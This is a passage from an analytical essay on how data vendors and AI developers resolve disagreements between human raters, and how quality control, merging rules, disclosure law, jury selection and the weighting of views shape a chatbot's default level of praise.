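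Disagreements over safety refusals, such as whether a chatbot should discuss physical punishment of pets, are closer to value disputes. Refusals were a cause of 16% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and none of those in HelpSteer2. If the MultiPref sample is typical, about 6% of all its comparisons involve a disagreement of this kind. The list of causes has no category for warmth or flattery, so the short story might have been classified under aesthetic taste.

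A small share of the labels can still determine how a chatbot handles a particular question. Suppose a client buys 100,000 labels and 1,000 of them involve praise for someone's effort. The other 99,000, on subjects such as code and recipes, contain little information about whether to call a rejected writer brave. If quality staff change most of the 1,000 labels, they may largely determine the chatbot's behaviour on that point while its average performance hardly changes.

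Such changes can be hard to see in average scores. When Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref, crowdworkers' labels and experts' labels gave the same order, as they did for the six models in MT-Bench. This supports the view that disagreements cancel out, at least for someone who only wants to know which model is best.

The result depends on having few models, however. Changing the group of judges shifted a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which matters only if a rival is close. Jha estimated the chance that such a change would move at least one model to a different place:

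| Models in the ranking | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

These estimates assume evenly spaced models and independent shifts. Models in real rankings are often bunched together, which would make them even more likely to change places.

### Whether the labels reach the model

Contested labels would also matter less if developers did not train on them. In a 2024 article on Google's rules for Gemini raters, Engadget quoted the company as saying that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". Google said they help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems are working.

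In an overview of its guidelines for search raters, Google says that ratings do not directly affect how a page appears in results and instead help it measure its systems. This wording leaves open the possibility that ratings affect results indirectly. PPC Land reports that Google's Pandu Nayak testified in the US antitrust case against the company that a search model called RankEmbed uses human raters' scores together with 70 days of search logs. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) likewise describes data from about 16,000 contract raters as helping to test and train Google's rankings.

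Both accounts can be true. One person's rating of a page does not change that page's search ranking, but many ratings together can train a model that changes the ranking of all pages. The same could apply to Gemini, though evidence from Search cannot show that it does. In its antitrust opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cited a list of data that Google and its competitors use to pre-train language models, which included "human evaluation data". It is unclear from the passage whose evaluations these are or whether they include Gemini raters' scores.

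Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, they can still influence which version of a product people get. For Search, Google describes side-by-side tests in which raters compare results from the current system with those from a proposed improvement. A chatbot developer could run the same kind of test with two versions that differ mainly in how much they praise users.

Using raters' labels to choose which version of a model to release could give the majority more power than using them for training. If 60% of the labels favour the warmer version, a reward model trained on individual labels learns a mild preference for warmth, but a developer that releases whichever version the majority prefers gives everyone the warmer one. A quality-control rule that moved the result from 49% to 51% would then change what every user sees, unless the developer also weighed other evidence, as most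 presumably do.

Several experiments show that the choice of training labels changes the model. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each of their two sets of labels and tested them against people's judgements of whether an item broke the rule. The classifiers trained on the feature checklists were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the training data. So a systematic difference in labels that a designer could overlook carried over into the models' decisions.

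Reward models are the closer comparison for a chatbot. *Diverging Preferences* compares two versions of reward models based on Meta's language model Llama 3, one trained on majority labels and the other on every rater's individual label. On MultiPref pairs where raters largely agreed, the model assigned its preferred reply an average probability of 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with individual ones. The difference was smaller on HelpSteer2, at 0.75 and 0.72.

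The merging rule therefore affected how confident the model became, as the arithmetic for the short story suggested. But training on individual labels made the model less confident in general without teaching it which questions people dispute. Both versions were about as decisive on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed. The researchers also tested Skywork, a large reward model trained by other developers, which gave its preferred reply an average probability of 0.84 when raters agreed and 0.76 when most of them had called the pair a tie.

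*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) shows in more detail how merging labels affects a model. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for a dataset on sexism, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect. They trained some classifiers on the majority label and others on the proportion of raters who chose each label, so a two-to-one vote that a comment was sexist counted as two-thirds sexist.

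Overall scores stayed about the same, but classifiers trained on proportions matched the raters better on comments that had divided them and worse on comments where all three had agreed. These classifiers still could not reliably identify which comments were contested. A client that compared only the overall scores would conclude that the merging rule made no difference, although it had changed how the classifiers treated contested comments.

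Quality control also affected which disagreements the classifiers could learn from. In a first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. The researchers then required raters to have been born in that country and to hold its nationality as well. That makes sense for a study of how each community judges sexism in its own dialect, but it also means that none of the classifiers learned from the labels of people who had moved between countries, whose views might have differed most.

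## Disclosure and designs that keep disagreement visible

Outsiders can check how a labelling project settled its disputes only if someone publishes the method, and even academic researchers usually don't. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the papers and fill in a form about each of the 2,667 labelling tasks in them.

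| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper gives it |
|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | 90.4% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| The guideline itself | 34.1% |
| A method for settling disagreements | 23.9% |
| Any training for raters | 18.7% |

Of the 637 tasks with a named method for handling disagreement, 336 used a majority vote, 128 used discussion between raters and 56 used an expert's ruling. Only 14 kept the disagreement as a distribution of labels. The other 2,030 tasks had no named method, but this was not always an omission, since some had one rater per item or averaged the scores.

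Researchers released their guidelines for 20% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 40% in 2022–2025. Over the same periods, the share of tasks with a named method for settling disagreements rose only from 22.6% to 24.4%.

These figures are approximate because many papers are vague. When two people filled in the form for the same task, they agreed only 66% of the time on whether the paper gave readers a usable guideline. To check the model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues filled in the form by hand for 72 tasks and settled disagreements by discussion or through a third person. This cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task. They started with 61 papers but kept only 41, partly because they couldn't agree on how many tasks some of the others contained, so the most confusing papers were less likely to be included.

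### What AI developers disclose

Commercial developers have less reason than academics to publish such details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Three concern data that people create for a model: who supplies it, what instructions the workers get, and how they are paid and protected. None concerns how anyone settles disagreements between raters.

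OpenAI scored zero on all three for its o3 model. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), marks each one "Not disclosed". Across all 12 indicators on how companies acquire data, OpenAI scored 8%, Anthropic 25%, Google 33% and IBM 100%. OpenAI's single point was for describing its web crawler.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may want such information more than ChatGPT's users do. But a developer could get full marks and still leave much of a vendor's work undisclosed. If the vendor deals directly with raters, the developer only has to publish the instructions it gave the vendor, not those the vendor gave the raters. A developer can also earn the point for labour practices by stating that it doesn't know what they are. Anthropic could have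 met both requirements without knowing about Surge AI's spreadsheet of banned websites.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Wan and colleagues' account of how they settled scoring disagreements is a useful model for vendors. Two people independently gave each of the 1,300 scores. They agreed on 89.4% and discussed the remaining 138 until they reached consensus. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. A vendor could similarly publish a labelling job's agreement rate, how disagreements were resolved, and how much later objections and information changed the results, without revealing any of the items.

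### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to disclose information about their training data. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU AI Office. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data, AI-generated data and any other sources.

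OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists human labelling under "other sources". According to the entry, "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve the models on many tasks; for example, professionals created data about real-world knowledge work. It doesn't include vendors' names, guidelines or rules for disputes. The template requires only a narrative description here, so the entry may well comply. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including their data curation methods, and give it to the AI Office on request, so regulators could learn more than the public.

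California's Training Data Transparency Act comes a little closer to covering labelling. Developers must describe the types of labels in their datasets and state whether they cleaned or modified the data. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general. Neither law requires a developer to publish how it or its vendors settle disagreements between raters.

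Some secrecy is reasonable. Raters could memorise a published answer key, and a detailed safety guideline could help people get round it. These reasons don't apply to gold items that a vendor no longer uses, or to the number of labels that reviewers changed.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains a fuller set of questions for dataset creators. The questions cover the precise instructions raters received, whether anyone analysed patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. They also cover which perspectives would be harmful to include and how the developers screened them out.

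The worked answers describe an imaginary dataset of tweets. Its developers pick several tweets that they agree are "unambiguously toxic" and reject any rater who labels them otherwise. The answer key for this entry test is based on the developers' own views, so the test could remove dissenters as well as trolls. But a reader of the completed form would at least know about the test and could ask to see the tweets. Díaz and colleagues ask nothing about reviewers or adjudicators, so a vendor could answer every question without revealing who overruled whom.

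### Releasing every rater's label

A vendor can deliver all the individual labels along with the merged one, as Aroyo and colleagues did for their 350 chatbot conversations. This costs almost nothing when several raters have already judged each item. In the worked example, the client would see that raters chose B 23% of the time, rather than the 13% left after a majority vote.

Even then, the client would not learn that the original applicants, including those who failed the entry test, would have chosen B 38% of the time. To reveal that, the vendor would also have to release the answer key and the failed applicants' test answers.

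Individual labels are most useful if each rater has a code, because a client can then see whether the same people are repeatedly overruled. But a long list of one person's answers about religion, sex and politics is sensitive even without a name. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing demographic details can make raters identifiable. A vendor could publish only the label counts for each item and let vetted researchers see the codes.

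Keeping every label can also hide careless work. Suppose a fifth of the raters in the filtered pool click at random. B's share of individual labels rises from 23% to 28%, and a vendor could present the increase as diversity of opinion. A pool of careful raters would produce the same figure if 26% of them held view B, instead of 18%. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the overall percentages, but they could from the raters' answers to clear items.

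### Separating errors from disagreement

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) object to treating every label as equally valid, because raters get tired and misread things. The paper divides tasks into three kinds. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Identifying an ambiguous image can produce some reasonable disagreement even with a good guideline. Identifying sexist language depends on raters' own beliefs and experiences, so a project should record their differences.

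This helps a client choose a procedure for a whole job, but a single item can produce both errors and honest disagreement. One rater may prefer reply A about the short story because it is kind, and another may prefer it because they mistakenly thought the magazines had accepted the story.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against trying to remove disagreement with ever more detailed definitions. They recount a study of television violence whose raters agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A client that defines "appropriately warm" in 40 pages could get consistent labels that few users would recognise as warmth. The danger is greatest when the client wants to know what people think. A client enforcing a policy may accept some odd results in return for consistency.

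In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a way to separate errors from disagreement. Four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a reason for each label. In a second round, each rater judged whether every reason, including their own, made sense for its label.

The raters wrote 1,933 reasons for their labels and made 7,732 judgements about those reasons. The researchers treated a label as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer accepted their own reasons for it. If raters stood by their reasons for different labels, the disagreement counted as genuine. GPT-4 was the best of the automatic methods at finding the errors but did worse than people.

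The rater who thought the magazines had accepted the short story would probably withdraw that reason on a second reading. The rater who valued kindness would keep that reason, and a rater who prefers B might find it sensible while still disagreeing with the choice. The vendor could then correct the first label and keep the other two.

The second round is expensive because, with three raters, it adds nine judgements of reasons to each item's three labels. A vendor can save money by running it only on items where raters split. On a job of 5,000 items, a fifth of them contested, about 1,100 would need a second round, adding roughly 9,900 judgements to the original 15,000 labels. Raters would also have to write the reasons, and the vendor would miss contested items on which all three happened to agree.

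The rule for deciding what counts as an error also matters. If a label survives only when most other raters accept its reason, the minority can be outvoted again in the second round. Letting raters validate their own reasons avoids this, but it also protects the errors of raters who are stubborn or good at inventing explanations. VariErr's success is encouraging, but its sentences involve questions of meaning more than values, so the results don't show how well the method would work on praise and flattery.

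### Training on the distribution of labels

A developer can train a reward model on the proportion of raters who chose each reply. If *q* is the share who preferred A and *p* is the probability the model gives to A, the usual training loss is:

L(p) = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so the best fit for the three-to-two split on the short story was 0.6.

The proportion of raters who choose each answer is unreliable when few people judge each item. If the true proportion is 60% and five people rate the item, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take 96 raters per item. A client might be able to afford that for a few hundred items that represent the main kinds of dispute.

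Recent results are mixed. The models that learned from individual labels in *Diverging Preferences*, and from proportions in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, still couldn't reliably identify which items people dispute. *Diverging Preferences* reports more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range can warn the developer that people may disagree, which is useful even if the developer follows the majority.

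The 2025 edition of *Learning With Disagreements*, a research competition that included the VariErr data, had separate tasks for predicting the spread of labels and predicting each rater's answer. The second task is harder, but it lets a developer ask which raters' answers produce the spread.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system around that question in *Jury Learning*. Their model learns from the individual labels in a dataset to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer chooses what kinds of people sit on a jury and in what proportions. The system then repeatedly draws jurors who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them.

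Gordon and colleagues asked people with experience of content moderation to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The participants chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the outcomes compared with the usual method of merging everyone's labels. The 14% figure measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new outcomes were better.

The worked example shows how sensitive the result can be. Suppose five jurors decide each contested item by majority vote, and the predictions of their votes are perfect.

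| Jury | A's share of contested labels |
|---|---|
| Four A-raters, one B-rater | 96% |
| Three A-raters, two B-raters | 82% |
| Two A-raters, three B-raters | 41% |

Giving one seat to a B-rater instead of an A-rater can halve A's share. The mix of raters has a similar effect in an ordinary labelling job, but there it results from recruitment and the entry test, and often nobody has chosen it. With a jury, the developer has to write down the mix, so other people can dispute it.

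In practice, developers would rarely know who holds view A or B. They would probably use age, sex or ethnicity instead, which requires personal data and can reduce people to a stereotype of their group. If the dataset contains few people from a group, the model may also predict their votes badly. The jury would then appear to represent them, even though their votes were mostly guesses. People who failed the entry test can't serve on the jury, because the dataset contains none of their labels.

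### Logging overrides

None of these methods shows what a reviewer or auditor did to a label afterwards. To show this, the vendor needs a log with the original labels, the new one, a code for the person who changed it, and the reason. The log should also record whether the guideline already settled the question and whether the ruling applies to other items. A chat instruction to raters to treat praise as flattery needs an entry too, even though it changes no existing label.

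Kulshreshtha and colleagues could find Centific's default because the original judgements still existed, but without a log of reasons they couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the default.

Logging need not take much time. Suppose a reviewer with view A checks every item on which raters split in the 5,000-item job, reversing about 110 labels from B to A and correcting about 30 plain mistakes. Logging these roughly 140 changes at a minute each would take less than two and a half hours. The log would show that nearly four-fifths of the changes favoured the same side of one question, which a client could not see from the final labels alone.

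A log is less useful if reviewers give "does not follow guideline" as the reason every time. Some might also leave bad labels uncorrected to avoid the paperwork. No published study seems to have measured either effect at a data vendor. The client could reduce the first problem by requiring reviewers to cite the clause they relied on and having a second person check a sample of the reasons.

Publishing reviewers' names would be a mistake, given the threats that a quality-assurance worker at Cognizant described. Identifying each reviewer by a code lets the client compare reviewers without exposing anyone to angry colleagues or the public. Outsiders may need only the totals, such as how many labels reviewers changed, in which direction and on what grounds.

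### Sending the question to the client or the public

A vendor can also use a log to decide which questions to send to the client. The 1,000 contested items in the worked example all raise much the same question about praise for effort, so the client could answer it once, with reasons, and add the answer to the guideline. The vendor could set those items aside in the meantime. Answering one question is far less work for the client than judging 1,000 items, but this approach works only if somebody notices that the items belong together and the client replies before the delivery date.

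The client's employees have no special authority over what counts as kindness, so a developer might consult the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

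The process was less useful for contested questions. The participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers left out rules that lacked enough support in both. For example, people disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither position became a rule. This is a sensible way to write a document that most people can accept, but users will still ask the model questions that involve that choice, and its other training will determine its answers.

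For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot replies and compared their views with its Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI treated their views as advice and made the final decision itself, adopting some changes but not others.

Public consultations are also slow and cover few questions. A vendor's team lead may rule on more disputes in a week than a consultation can handle in a year. Consultations probably work best for setting general policies, such as whether a chatbot should offer comfort that a user has not requested. Quality staff can then apply those policies to individual items.

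### Choosing whose view counts

However carefully a developer preserves disagreement, its chatbot has to give the rejected writer some reply. Suppose the reward model has correctly learned a score gap of 0.41 from the three-to-two split. Under the standard method of training a chatbot against a reward model, the ideal result is:

P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

P₀ is the probability that the chatbot would have given each reply before this training, and β sets how strongly the developer holds it to its earlier behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely before, and the chatbot must give one of them, the results are:

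| β | Chance that the chatbot gives reply A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a low β, a 60% preference among raters becomes almost a fixed rule. The developer's engineers usually choose β to keep training stable and improve overall performance, and may not realise that they are also deciding how often the model follows the minority's preference. A β of 1 preserves the raters' split exactly, but that isn't obviously fairer to users, because two rejected writers could get different treatment by chance.

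The developer could instead let users choose how much encouragement they want, which would satisfy many people on both sides. But somebody must still choose the default for users who never open the settings. They must also decide how much encouragement the setting allows, because a user who asks for constant praise is asking for the behaviour that Project Lily is meant to reduce.

If there is to be one default, the developer has to decide how much weight each view gets. Let *w* be the weight given to people with view A, and 1 − w the weight given to people with view B. In the worked example, A-raters choose A with probability 0.9 and B-raters with probability 0.2, so A has more support than B when:

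0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.5, which means w > 3/7, or about 43%

Counting every applicant equally gives view A a weight of 60%, so A wins. A also wins narrowly if each view gets half the weight. B wins if the developer gives view B a weight of 60%, perhaps because it believes that flattery does lasting harm and bluntness hurts only briefly.

More labels would give a better estimate of how many people hold each view, but they wouldn't settle whose view should count for more. That depends on who will use the chatbot, who is most likely to be hurt and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Evidence can help with all three, but people who accept the same evidence may still weight the views differently. Counting every labeler equally is also a choice, and its result depends on whom the vendor recruited.

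The developer could publish the default along with the weights behind it, the reasons for those weights, the share of raters who disagreed, and the job title of the person who approved the default. A writer who found the chatbot cold could then challenge that decision, and the developer would have to defend it without calling it the raters' consensus.
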